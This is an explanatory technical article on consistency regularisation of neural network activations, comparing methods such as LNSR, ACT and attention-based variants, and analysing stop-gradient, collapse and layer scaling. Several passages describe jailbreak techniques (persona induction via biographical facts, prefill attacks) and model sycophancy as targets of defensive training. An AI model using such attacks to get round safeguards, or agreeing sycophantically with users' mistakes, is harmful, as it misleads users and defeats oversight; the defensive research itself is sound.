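# Consistency regularisation of hidden representations, and whether stable activations predict generalisation

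## What it means for a network's internal activations to be stable

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output by passing it through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. Consistency regularisation of these hidden representations means disturbing the network slightly during training, measuring how far the numbers move, and adding that distance to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Training then favours weights that keep the numbers nearly the same under the disturbance. "Regularisation" is the general name for methods that keep a network from fitting its training examples too closely.

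Researchers train networks to have stable activations in the hope that the networks will perform better on new data. *Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles* (Bachman, Alsharif and Precup, 2014) gives the intuition that a model that withstands noise should generalise better than one that small perturbations disrupt. Whether that holds depends a good deal on what "stable" and "new" mean, and both words have been used loosely.

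### Layers, activations and fine-tuning

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its method with a multiple-choice question like "What is 2 + 2? (A) 4 (B) 5". A language model first splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a vector. A stack of layers then updates the vectors. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to the existing vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately.

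An activation, or hidden representation, is the vector at a given layer and token position. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight Meta model that researchers in this field often use, has 32 layers, so a twenty-token prompt yields 640 of these vectors. The model uses the last one to compute a probability for every possible next token, including "A" and "B".

Adding the sentence "a maths expert usually answers (B)" before the question leaves the arithmetic unchanged, but attention carries information from the new sentence to the question's tokens, so their activations shift. The run on the original prompt is the reference pass, and the run on the altered prompt is the perturbed pass. If the vectors for the shared tokens hardly differ between the two, the activations are stable under this perturbation. A large difference may change the answer to (B), but it leaves the output unchanged if it is in a direction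 that has no effect on later layers. A small difference in a sensitive direction can also change the output. Other perturbations include random noise in the activations and small changes to the weights.

Many of the relevant experiments use supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on example inputs with desired outputs, adjusting the weights so that the desired tokens become more probable. With few examples, the model can learn accidental patterns in them or lose abilities it had before. One way to fine-tune that takes less compute is to freeze the original weights and train only low-rank adapters (LoRA), small matrices that sit beside the original ones in each layer. Switching the adapters off restores the original model. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses this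 to get both passes from one network, running the clean prompt with the adapters off and the altered prompt with them on.

### What counts as new data

*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) distinguishes in-distribution from out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation using the example of a translation system trained on United Nations documents. Testing the system on more UN documents is an in-distribution problem, because the same process generated the training and test data. Every other generalisation problem, such as testing it on text messages, is OOD. Many authors write "out-of-domain" for the same idea, and *Methods for Estimating and Improving Robustness of Language Models* (2022) uses "distribution" and "domain" interchangeably, where a domain is a set of texts that share a property such as topic, style or genre.

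Experiments apply the label "out-of-domain" to quite different tests. *Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2022) keeps the task the same and changes the source of the data. It fine-tunes a model to find answers in Wikipedia passages, then tests it on six other question-answering sets. Two of these also come from Wikipedia, and the other four use material such as film plots, school exams and biomedical text. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model's F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, was 94.3 on the original source and between 51.9 and 88.0 on the new sets. Some of that drop may be due to harder questions rather than unfamiliar text.

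In *Learning from the Undesirable*, Nam, Kim and Jeong (2025) fine-tune on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, and count unrelated tasks, which test general knowledge, reasoning and helpfulness, as out-of-domain. They count two other maths datasets as in-domain, although Hua and colleagues would call these out-of-domain. A good score on the unrelated tasks mostly shows that fine-tuning did little damage. Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.1 on the reasoning tasks before ordinary fine-tuning and 65.1 after it, so a method that recovers the lost point has preserved an old skill rather than carried a new one over to unfamiliar material.

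Safety researchers often use "out of distribution" to mean an attack that was absent from training. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) criticises earlier adversarial training for failing on such attacks and claims that its own method generalises to them. In one test, Gautam and colleagues train a model to resist a prompt that uses harmless-looking biographical facts to make it adopt the persona of Hitler. They then try 44 personas, 43 of which the model was not trained to resist. They also train against one type of attack and test against another. In image classification, *Generalist++* (2025) reports resistance to "OOD attacks", but these are test pictures with changes such as altered brightness or blur, and no attacker is involved.

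This breadth has some precedent in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023), which counts adversarial robustness, domain generalisation and dataset bias as three lines of out-of-distribution research. Tests for dataset bias check whether a model relies on a spurious feature, one that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not in general. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) points out that large language models are trained on corpora so vast that nobody can say precisely what lies outside them. In practice, "out-of-distribution" for a fine-tuned language model usually means unlike the fine-tuning set, though similar text may well have appeared in the pretraining data.

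### Three properties that share a name

Sometimes "stable" describes the training procedure, meaning that a model's score changes little when it is fine-tuned repeatedly on the same data with different random seeds. The seed sets the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. Hua and colleagues did this 25 times with the language model BERT-large on RTE, a small dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. With ordinary fine-tuning, the mean score was 70.1 and the standard deviation was 1.84 points. With LNSR, their penalty on how far noise moves each layer's activations, the mean was 73.3 and the standard deviation was 1.55.

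Activation stability is a property of a single trained network under a particular kind of perturbation. Hua and colleagues measured it in RoBERTa-large by adding random noise to a layer's input, at 5% of the input's magnitude, and tracking how far the later layers' activations deviated from their original values. The deviation shrank quickly in the lower layers, then became erratic in higher ones, roughly layers 14 to 20. This measurement uses no labels, so one can make it without knowing whether the network's answers are right.

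Stability can also mean that performance holds up on new data, in any of the senses above. Prompt wording is a borderline case. Nam and colleagues penalise the movement of activations after a simulated harmful weight update, and report that this cut the standard deviation of accuracy across five rewordings of the GSM8k prompts by 92.1%. This result measures sensitivity to phrasing, so it is not comparable with the spread over seeds in Hua and colleagues' experiments.

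A high average score and low variation across seeds do not always occur together. Hua and colleagues tried a variant of their penalty with noise confined to directions that lead towards neighbouring data points. On RTE, it raised BERT-large's mean score further, to 74.3, but the spread over seeds went back up to 1.78. A model can also generalise badly across seeds. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of cities, varying only the seed. They then fine-tuned each one to compute angles between cities within the Americas, or within the rest of the world, and tested it on angles that mixed the two groups. When they repeated the fine-tuning of selected models with fourteen seeds each, the models that had generalised badly continued to do so whatever the fine-tuning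 seed.

A network that produced the same activations for every input would be perfectly stable but useless. Training can produce something close to this. Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, found that if they raised the weight of their consistency term too quickly at the start of training, the network got stuck in a state where it no longer classified anything meaningfully.

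It is an open question whether networks with stable activations also vary less between training runs and perform better on new data. The second is much harder to argue for. *Regularization with Latent Space Virtual Adversarial Training* (Osada, Ahsan and colleagues, 2020) states the assumption behind consistency methods, which is that nearby inputs probably should have the same output. But a biomedical question differs from a question about a Wikipedia article by much more than slight noise. Stability under noise would help with that shift only if it came with something broader, such as reliance on features that matter in both domains.

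### From consistent outputs to consistent hidden layers

The idea is older than language models. *Semi-Supervised Learning via Compact Latent Space Clustering* (Kamnitsas, Castro and colleagues, 2018) traces it to a 1995 result by Bishop that making a network's mapping consistent under input noise can improve generalisation. Most later development was in semi-supervised learning, where only a few training examples have labels. A consistency term needs no labels, so it can use every example.

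Bachman and colleagues treated a network under random disturbance as a "pseudo-ensemble", a family of child networks that share one parent's weights. Their main example is dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Their regulariser penalised disagreement between the parent and its children. On fully labelled handwritten digits, a version that acted only on the output had an error of 1.08%, compared with 1.05% for standard dropout. The general formula also summed penalties over the hidden layers, and some of their semi-supervised experiments used these terms. Researchers were therefore considering hidden layers alongside outputs from the start.

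Still, for some years most methods compared outputs rather than hidden activations. Laine and Aila's Π-model runs each image through the network twice, with different dropout and random alterations of the image each time, and penalises the squared difference between the two predictions. Laine and Aila presented it as a simplification of part of the ladder network, an earlier design that compared a clean branch with a corrupted one and needed learned denoising functions between them. On in-distribution test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the Π-model cut the error from 35.6% to 16.6% when 4,000 of the 50,000 training images had labels, but only from 7.3% to 6.9% when all of them did.

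Virtual adversarial training replaced random perturbations with the one that changes the prediction most. Unsupervised data augmentation (Xie and colleagues, 2020) trains a network to make consistent predictions on an unlabelled example and an altered copy of it, and Irpan and colleagues cite it as a precursor to their own work. In 2018, Kamnitsas and colleagues allowed consistency regularisation to apply to either outputs or hidden activations, but in 2020 Osada and colleagues defined it only in terms of outputs.

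In work on language models, hidden layers became a main focus of consistency regularisation. Hua and colleagues penalised changes in activations throughout BERT's layers. Irpan and colleagues penalised differences in the residual stream between clean and altered prompts. They reasoned that this method, which they call ACT, constrains the computation more directly than matching answers does. Gautam and colleagues leave the choice of target open, applying consistency to the output, the residual stream, the MLP activations or the attention pattern.

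This history doesn't settle much about out-of-distribution (OOD) performance. Error rates on held-out CIFAR-10 photographs are evidence that consistency regularisation helps a network use unlabelled data from the same source, not that it helps on data from other sources.

### A causal claim and a predictive claim

The claim that stable activations accompany better generalisation can be causal or predictive. The causal claim is that lowering the consistency penalty during training improves performance on new data. The predictive claim is that, before seeing the test results, you can use measured stability to predict which of several models will generalise, or which of one model's answers to trust.

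Stable activations could predict generalisation even if penalising instability did not improve it. Good models might be stable as a by-product of having learned the right features, in which case forcing stability on a poor model would achieve nothing. Conversely, the penalty might help, yet ordinary models might differ in so many other ways that their stability is a poor guide to how well they generalise. Stability could also preserve a mistake. As *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) puts it, "Consistency is not the same as correctness".

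To support the causal claim, researchers need to train the same model on the same data with and without the penalty, using several seeds and equal tuning effort, and then test on new data. They should also check that the activations did become more stable. Even then, the perturbation itself might account for a gain, since noisy inputs act as extra training data. Hua and colleagues control for this with runs that add the noise but omit the penalty. To attribute a gain to the hidden layers in particular, researchers also need to compare against a penalty on the output alone.

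Testing the predictive claim requires a different design. Researchers would need to measure stability in many models that nobody trained for it, then check whether it predicts which models do well on new data. It should predict this better than easily computed measures such as in-distribution accuracy. Hua and colleagues observed something similar before they built their penalty. Among several fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa-large, those less sensitive to noise tended to be more accurate, though accuracy was measured on the dataset used for fine-tuning.

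Across Yang and Park's 278 models, pretraining loss varied within a 5% band, while accuracy on the mixed-group angles after fine-tuning ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Lower loss correlated with better generalisation (r = −0.41) but was not a useful predictor, since only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalised well, about as many as random selection would give. In-distribution accuracy also predicted generalisation poorly. Ranking the models by a linear probe, a simple readout from the pretrained activations, worked better and placed 7 of the 15 in the top tenth.

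They tested for causation separately rather than relying on the probe result. In another version of the setup, they fed the true coordinates of each city into the residual stream, and accuracy on the mixed groups rose from 0.17 to 0.90. With shuffled coordinates, which marked each city just as clearly but put it in the wrong place, accuracy stayed at 0.17. This intervention changed what the activations encoded, not how stable they were, so it does not test either claim about stability. A convincing causal case for stability would need a control as precise as the shuffled coordinates.

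## How the consistency penalty is computed

Training with a consistency penalty minimises an ordinary task loss plus one extra term:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{\ell} c_\ell \, d\big(h_\ell, \tilde h_\ell\big)$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $h_\ell$ for the activations at layer $\ell$ in the reference pass, and $\tilde h_\ell$ for the activations at the same layer in the perturbed pass. The function $d$ measures the distance between the two sets of activations. The coefficient $c_\ell$ weights layer $\ell$ within the penalty, and $\lambda$ weights the whole penalty relative to the task loss, so setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training.

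Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) wrote the penalty in this layer-by-layer form in *Consistency Regularization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, where it acts on a network that learns to tell real pictures from computer-generated ones. Africa and Mani define it more broadly as the expected distance between $f(x, \tau_1)$ and $f(x, \tau_2)$, where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are two disturbances of the same input and $f$ can be any function of the network's outputs or internal states. Output consistency is the case where $f$ is the prediction. Neither pass has to use the undisturbed input. Their definition leaves out the task loss, which suits ACT because ACT trains on prompts alone, without example answers.

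### One training step

LNSR is about the simplest version for language models. Hua, Li and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Noise Stability Regularization for Improving BERT Fine-tuning*, and one step of it goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of training examples.
2. Run the network on each example as usual, keep the activations, and compute the task loss from the output. This is the reference pass.
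3. Draw random noise, add it to the input of a chosen layer $b$, and run the network again. This is the perturbed pass.
4. At every layer from $b$ to the last, square the distance between the two activation vectors, multiply by that layer's weight, and add the result to a running total.
5. Add the total to the task loss, compute the gradient (how much the sum would change with each of the network's weights), and adjust the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

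Each training step uses new noise. Only training uses the perturbed pass, so the finished network needs no more compute to run than the same network trained without the penalty.

For example, a network might have two layers with one activation each, $h_1 = 2x$ and $h_2 = 3h_1$. For the input $x = 1$, the reference activations are 2 and 6. Adding noise of 0.1 to the input changes them to 2.2 and 6.6. The squared distances are $0.2^2 = 0.04$ and $0.6^2 = 0.36$, and their mean is 0.20. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalty adds 0.10 to the task loss. Both activations changed by 10%, but the second layer accounts for nine-tenths of the penalty, so the layer weights matter.

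The penalty compares the network with itself, whereas training on noisy inputs, an older technique, feeds the network $x + \varepsilon$ and compares its output with the correct label. Hua and colleagues also point out that the extra term noisy training implicitly adds to the loss can be negative, so it can reward some kinds of roughness, while the penalty, a sum of squared distances, can't fall below zero.

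The extra time per training step depends mostly on how long the perturbation takes to compute. Random noise takes almost no time to generate, so most of the added time comes from the additional pass. LfU has to compute a gradient before it can perturb anything. Nam and colleagues timed an ordinary fine-tuning step for Llama-3.1-8B at about 1,390 milliseconds on one H100 processor. A step took 4,140 milliseconds with their weight perturbation and 2,330 with a variant that perturbs activations.

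Methods differ in what they perturb, where they measure the effect, which distance they use and what they treat as the target. The table gives these choices for six methods. MLPCT and AttCT, both from Gautam and colleagues, work like ACT but act on the MLP and on attention respectively.

| Method | Perturbation | Place of measurement | Distance | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Shifted or flipped picture | Last layer | Squared error | Current network, no stop-gradient |
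| LNSR (Hua and colleagues) | Random noise at one layer's input | That layer and all later ones | Squared error | Current network, no stop-gradient |
| LfU (Nam and colleagues) | One harmful update to added weights or vectors | All layers | Squared error | Current network, stop-gradient |
| ACT (Irpan and colleagues) | Text added to the prompt | Residual stream, all layers | Squared error | Frozen copy |
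| MLPCT (Gautam and colleagues) | Text added to the prompt | MLP activations, all layers | Cosine | Frozen copy |
| AttCT (Gautam and colleagues) | Text added to the prompt | Attention weights, all layers | Jensen–Shannon | Frozen copy |

### What to perturb

Random noise has no preferred direction, and an activation vector in a language model has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so a random step probably produces a vector that no real text would produce. The 2022 version of LNSR by Hua and colleagues is designed to avoid this. It finds the nearest neighbours of an input, takes the direction from the input to each one, makes these directions perpendicular to one another, and adds a random amount of each. The disturbed point then stays in the region between real examples.

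Dropout is another source of randomness. When it acts on both passes, as in Laine and Aila's Π-model, neither pass is clean, and the penalty treats them alike.

Altering the input itself requires judging which changes should make no difference. This is fairly easy for images. Zhang and colleagues shift small images by up to four pixels and flip them horizontally, which doesn't change what they depict. It is harder for prompts. In an example pair from Africa and Mani, the clean prompt asks whether to do anything with a small emergency fund or leave it in a savings account, and the altered prompt adds that the user is willing to take significant risks for higher returns. Training then pushes the model to treat the two alike, though a human adviser might reasonably answer them differently. The penalty is computed the same way whether the added text is a distraction or relevant information, so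 whoever writes the prompt pairs has to decide which it is.

LfU perturbs the network rather than its input. It attaches fresh low-rank adapters to every layer and computes the gradient of the task loss with respect to them. It then takes a single step uphill, so that the model gets worse at the training examples:

$$\theta_{\text{aux}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{aux}} + \alpha \, \frac{\nabla L_{\text{task}}(\theta_{\text{aux}})}{\lVert \nabla L_{\text{task}}(\theta_{\text{aux}}) \rVert}$$

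Dividing by the gradient's length fixes the step's length at $\alpha$, which is usually 0.1. The same input then goes through the worsened model to give the perturbed activations. "Undesirable" in the method's name means only that the update raises the loss on the training examples. If the examples are maths problems, the undesirable model is slightly worse at maths. The variant that needs less compute leaves the weights unchanged and adds a vector $d_\ell$ to the activations at each layer, again using one gradient step that raises the loss.

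### Where to measure the distance

A penalty can cover one layer, several or all of them. Zhang and colleagues' formula allows any range of layers, but they found the last layer sufficient for their purpose, so in practice they used a form of output consistency. Within a transformer layer, the penalty can apply to the residual stream, the MLP activations or the attention weights, which set how much each token draws on every earlier one.

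The choice of which weights to train also matters. Irpan and colleagues train only the attention weights, to save memory, and Gautam and colleagues put their adapters there too. In both cases the MLPs keep their original weights, so the network can reduce the penalty only by changing what attention brings in from other tokens. MLPCT relies on this, because a frozen MLP will produce the same activations on both prompts if it receives the same input from attention.

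With prompts, the altered version is longer than the original, so it isn't obvious which tokens to compare. Irpan and colleagues first enforced consistency at all token positions, but training diverged. They then restricted the penalty to the longest run of tokens with which both prompts end. If the altered prompt is "A maths expert usually answers (B). What is 2 + 2?", this run is the question. When an attacker adds text after the question, the prompts share little or no ending apart from the marker that closes them, but they report that ACT still gave some protection against such attacks. Gautam and colleagues instead match the shared content by its character positions.

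A penalty on the prompt's activations has no effect against prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the first few words of the model's answer, such as "Yes, absolutely", and lets the model continue. In these models, a token's activations can't depend on later tokens, so the prompt's activations are identical with and without the added words. The distance between them is zero before training starts, and so is the gradient. Gautam and colleagues note that an output penalty still works because it acts on the predictions after the added words. A low consistency penalty is therefore evidence of robustness only if the perturbation can affect the activations being compared.

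### Which distance to use

Squared error adds up the squared differences between the coordinates of the two vectors, so it depends on both their lengths and their directions. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so it depends only on their directions. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a squared error of 25 and a cosine distance of zero. In the two-layer example above, where each activation is a single positive number, cosine distance would be zero however much the noise changed the size of the activations.

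If each vector is first divided by its own length, the squared error between two vectors is exactly twice their cosine distance, as Chen and He (2020) note in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*. This makes one result from Gautam and colleagues puzzling. When they trained Gemma-3-4B to resist sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken suggestion), MLPCT with cosine distance cut their measure of sycophancy by 87%, but with squared error on length-normalised vectors it cut it by only 33%. They attribute the gap to normalisation, which they say destroys informative differences in magnitude between active and inactive features. But dividing a vector by its length preserves the ratios between its coordinates, and cosine distance also discards the overall length. The cause is more likely to be a difference in scale. Averaging a squared error over thousands of coordinates gives a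 far smaller number than cosine distance does, and they kept the learning rate fixed. An experiment meant to compare distances can therefore easily end up comparing effective values of $\lambda$.

Attention weights call for a different measure because they form a probability distribution: for each token, the weights on the earlier tokens add up to one. AttCT uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their average $M$:

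$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\Vert\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Suppose an attention head puts all its weight on one token in the reference pass and on a different token in the perturbed pass. The KL divergence is then infinite, which would make training fail, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), its maximum. Gautam and colleagues tried seven losses for attention. Those based on squared error reached values in the hundreds, while the Jensen–Shannon versions stayed near 0.01 and gave the smoothest training.

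Values of $\lambda$ from different papers are not comparable, because each distance has its own units. For example, the 100,000-fold difference between the weight of 0.0001 in ACT and the weight of 10 used by Zhang and colleagues doesn't measure how much more consistency matters in one than in the other.

### What serves as the target, and what stop-gradient does

The gradient can flow through both passes, so training may move either set of activations to bring them together. Alternatively, a stop-gradient holds the reference activations fixed during the step, so only the perturbed ones can move. The penalty has the same value in both cases but affects the weights differently.

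Take a single layer $h = wx$ with $w = 2$, $x = 1$ and noise $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The reference activation is 2 and the perturbed one is 2.2, so the squared distance is 0.04. If the gradient flows through both passes, the distance as a function of the weight is

$$\big(w(x + \varepsilon) - wx\big)^2 = w^2\varepsilon^2$$

and its gradient is $2w\varepsilon^2 = 0.04$. With a stop-gradient, training treats the reference activation as the constant 2, and the gradient is $2 \times (2.2 - 2) \times 1.1 = 0.44$. This is eleven times as large.

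If the noise is −0.1 instead, the perturbed activation is 1.8. The gradient without a stop-gradient is still 0.04, but with a stop-gradient it is $2 \times (1.8 - 2) \times 0.9 = -0.36$. Training moves weights against the gradient, so $w$ increases. The average of 0.44 and −0.36 is 0.04, the same as without the stop-gradient. In general, the gradient with the stop-gradient is $2w\varepsilon x + 2w\varepsilon^2$. If the noise is symmetric, the first term cancels over many steps because it changes sign with the noise. The average gradient is therefore the same in both versions, but it varies much more from step to step with the stop-gradient.

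The cancellation fails when the perturbation has a fixed direction. If the noise were +0.1 at every step, the stop-gradient version would shrink the weight eleven times as fast. If it were −0.1 at every step, the weight would keep growing until the task loss stopped it. The distance $w^2\varepsilon^2$ would grow too, so the penalty would increase sensitivity instead of reducing it as intended.

LfU combines a stop-gradient with a perturbation that always points uphill on the task loss. In the variant that needs less compute, the perturbed activation at the first layer is $h_1 + d_1$, so the squared distance there is $\lVert d_1 \rVert^2$. If training treats $d_1$ as fixed, this distance doesn't depend on the network's weights, and the penalty at that layer would have no effect without the stop-gradient. The stop-gradient makes the penalty push $h_1$ in the direction opposite to $d_1$, which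 to a first approximation lowers the task loss. At that layer, the penalty therefore seems to act more like additional training on the task than like pressure to become less sensitive to perturbations. At later layers, the earlier perturbation vectors have passed through the network's weights, so both effects can occur.

Nam and colleagues' settings are at least compatible with this reading, though that could be a coincidence. They mostly use $\alpha = 0.1$ with $\lambda = 5$, but for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they use $\alpha = 0.001$ with $\lambda = 500$. The larger $\lambda$ restores the part of the gradient that is proportional to the perturbation, since $\lambda\alpha$ is 0.5 in both cases. The penalty itself is still smaller, because a step 100 times smaller makes the squared distance roughly 10,000 times smaller and $\lambda$ is only 100 times larger.

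The last option is to take the target activations from a frozen copy of the network saved before training. ACT compares the trained model's activations on the altered prompt with the original model's activations on the clean prompt. This penalises the network for drifting from its original activations as well as for responding to the perturbation. A target computed by the current network changes during training, so it leaves the network freer to change.

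With a frozen target, the penalty can also reach zero while the trained network's clean and noisy activations still differ. In the one-weight example, the frozen target is 2. If the noise is always −0.1, the penalty reaches zero when $0.9w = 2$, or $w \approx 2.22$. The trained network then gives 2 on the noisy input but 2.22 on the clean one. These outputs differ by 0.22, compared with 0.2 before training. A network with many weights can often match the target on noisy inputs while keeping its clean activations unchanged, so this needn't happen in practice. But checking whether ACT made a model's activations more stable still requires comparing the trained model's clean and noisy passes, which the training loss doesn't do.

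### Collapse

The distance in the one-weight example is $w^2\varepsilon^2$, and the easiest way to make it zero is to set $w = 0$. The layer then outputs zero for every input, or a fixed number if it has a constant term. Researchers call this collapse, and every consistency penalty needs something to counter it. Stop-gradient alone is not enough here, because under symmetric noise the weight shrinks as fast on average as it would without stop-gradient.

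The task loss usually guards against collapse, because a network whose last layer is constant gives every input the same answer, which raises the task loss. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* how much this depends on fixed labels. They trained image classifiers to match each picture's activations to a vector for its label, and let training adjust the label vectors too. The loss can then reach its minimum with every picture and every label sharing one vector. On two standard sets of small images, training accuracy rose quickly and then fell, while the loss kept falling. In their simplified model, the decline comes from examples that the network can't classify consistently, and there is no collapse without them. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the desired tokens as fixed labels, so complete collapse should be rare unless $\lambda$ is far too large.

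Shrinkage is harder to rule out, because the task loss constrains only the output. If the task requires $h_2 = 6x$, the earlier two-layer network can still produce this output after its weights of 2 and 3 are replaced with 0.2 and 30. The squared distance falls from 0.04 to 0.0004 at the first layer and stays at 0.36 at the second. The mean penalty drops from 0.20 to 0.18, yet the output is exactly as sensitive to noise as before. Many transformers make such changes easy because they rescale the residual stream before each layer, so a smaller stream has almost the same effect. Dividing the distance by the length of the reference activation would cancel the effect of shrinkage. Hua and colleagues do this when they measure noise stability in their 2022 paper, but they train with a penalty that uses the absolute distance, so a drop in the penalty may not appear in the measurement.

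A frozen target protects much better against collapse. The original network's activations have a definite size and vary between inputs, so a collapsed network would be far from them. In the one-weight example, setting $w = 0$ gives a squared distance of 4 from the frozen target, compared with 0.04 for leaving the weight unchanged. But the target also holds useless or mistaken features in place along with the good ones.

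Shrinking the activations doesn't lower a cosine penalty, but making them constant does, since identical vectors have a cosine distance of zero. The clearest evidence comes from self-supervised learning, which trains a network to produce similar activations for two altered copies of each unlabelled picture, with no task loss to discourage constant outputs. In SimSiam, the method of Chen and He, a cosine loss without stop-gradient quickly led to constant outputs and 0.1% accuracy on a thousand-class test, which is chance. Stop-gradient raised accuracy to 67.7%, but it fell back to 0.1% when they removed a small extra network on one side of the comparison. They explain that without this network, stop-gradient halves the gradient of their symmetric loss and leaves its direction unchanged. Yao and colleagues add that stop-gradient changes the path that training takes but not the loss itself.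 The constant solution therefore still exists, and they note that an occasional run may still reach it.

VICReg (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) penalises collapse directly instead of using stop-gradient. One term penalises any coordinate whose standard deviation across a batch falls below a threshold, and another discourages redundancy between coordinates. *Variance-Covariance Regularization Improves Representation Learning* (2023) applies both terms to supervised training but drops the consistency term, on the grounds that it does little to diversify the features.

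None of the six penalties in the table includes a term of this kind, but a researcher can still check for collapse by tracking how much activations vary between inputs as the penalty falls. Chen and He did this by dividing each output vector by its length and computing the standard deviation of every coordinate over many images. A value near zero means collapse, and for $d$ coordinates a value near $1/\sqrt{d}$ means the outputs are well spread out.

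## What penalising every layer assumes

A layer-wise penalty adds up the distances between the activations from two passes at each layer, and a smaller total counts as better. This makes sense only under three conditions, any of which can fail. The activations from the two passes have to correspond coordinate by coordinate and token by token, distances at different layers have to be comparable, and a smaller change has to be better at every layer.

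### What a distance between activations measures

When one network produces both passes, their activations correspond coordinate by coordinate, because the same weights compute the 17th number, for example, each time. A frozen copy also works as a target as long as the trained network stays close to it. The coordinates of two separately trained networks wouldn't correspond, since nothing in their training puts the same feature in the same coordinate.

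The distance between the two vectors is harder to interpret, because shrinking one layer's weights and enlarging the next layer's can lower the penalty without changing what the network does. In the earlier two-layer network, $h_1 = 2x$ and $h_2 = 3h_1$, halving the first weight and doubling the second reduces the mean penalty from 0.20 to 0.185. Rescaling can't bring it below 0.18, because the output alone contributes that much. If only the first layer were penalised, rescaling could bring the penalty almost to zero.

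Cosine distance closes this loophole only when the whole vector shrinks by one factor. Suppose the reference activation is (1, 1) and the perturbed one is (1, 2), so their cosine distance is 0.051. If the layer divides its second coordinate by ten and the next layer multiplies it by ten, the network still computes the same function, but the vectors become (1, 0.1) and (1, 0.2) and the distance falls to 0.005.

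Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, gives a general result that covers such cases. Split a network into a part $h$, which turns the input into activations, and a head $g$, which turns the activations into a prediction. Many different pairs $(h, g)$ give the same predictions, and Sevetlidis calls the set of all such pairs a fibre. The theorem states that the predictions determine a property of the activations exactly when every pair in the fibre shares that property. Stability fails this test if the head is allowed to ignore part of the activations. Take any extra quantity $q(x)$ and append it:

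$$h^q(x) = \big(h(x),\, q(x)\big), \qquad g^q(u, v) = g(u)$$

The new head discards the extra numbers $q$, so every prediction stays the same. But if a perturbation changes $q$, the squared distance between the activations from the two passes grows by the squared change in $q$.

Sevetlidis did this with image classifiers for the standard datasets CIFAR-10 and STL-10, by appending a learned code for how each picture had been altered. The measured distance between the representations of original and altered pictures rose for every reported alteration, while accuracy and loss stayed exactly the same. The construction guarantees this outcome, so it proves that representations can become less stable without changing the model's behaviour, but not that this happens often in ordinary training.

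The result also depends on the network. If the head never gives the same output for two different activations, unchanged predictions imply unchanged activations. The last layer of a language model nearly meets this condition. Llama-3.1-8B turns 4,096 coordinates into scores for about 128,000 tokens, so two final vectors that point in different directions will almost always give different scores. Earlier layers have no such guarantee, and they make up most of the terms in a layer-wise sum.

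A distance can also be small because the activations have few directions in which to vary. Sevetlidis trained classifiers on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which a water or land background is a spurious feature, and chose models with similar ordinary accuracy. Models with a narrow bottleneck layer had the smallest distance, 0.278, compared with 0.387 after plain training. Their activations varied in only about two directions, compared with about 36 after plain training, and their accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was 55.2%, compared with 59.0%. Models with an explicit penalty on the distance had a distance of 0.326 and scored 63.1% on that combination. None of these accuracy differences is firm, because the standard deviations over ten seeds were 8 to 12 points, but the lack of directions plausibly explains the bottleneck models' small distance.

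### Layers of different size

Squared distances also give more weight to layers with longer activation vectors, which is why the second layer of the two-layer network made up nine-tenths of its penalty. The imbalance could be far greater in a deep network. If noise shifts every layer's activations by 5%, the squared distance is 0.25 for a vector of length 10 and 100 for a vector of length 200. Reducing both shifts by the same proportion would then lower the penalty 400 times as much at the layer with the longer vector. If the late layers have the longest vectors, a penalty on all layers could therefore act mainly on the last few.

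The lengths in this example are invented, but there is reason to expect activations to grow somewhat with depth, because each transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream. If 32 layers each added a vector of the same length in an unrelated direction, the squared length of the activations would be 32 times as great after the last layer as after the first. Irpan and colleagues and Nam and colleagues both average squared distances with equal weight on every layer, but neither group reports activation lengths by layer, so it is unclear how unevenly the layers contribute to their averages. Gautam and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they compared losses for attention. The loss based on squared distances between attention outputs grew exponentially in later layers, while the Jensen–Shannon loss stayed flat across layers.

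The ACT loss weight of 0.0001 gives some idea of how large the unweighted penalty can be. ACT sums squared differences over all the coordinates of a token's vector, which has 2,304 coordinates in Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model in the experiments. If each coordinate moved by 0.5, the squared distance would be 576 and the weighted penalty about 0.06. The weight scales every layer's term equally, so it does not correct the imbalance between layers.

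Multiplying the penalty by a constant may do little to the overall strength of training. Irpan and colleagues use AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size. The constant should therefore largely cancel out when the penalty is the only loss, as in ACT. They still report that their value worked well across model sizes, so some other part of the set-up, perhaps a cap on the size of gradients, may have made it matter.

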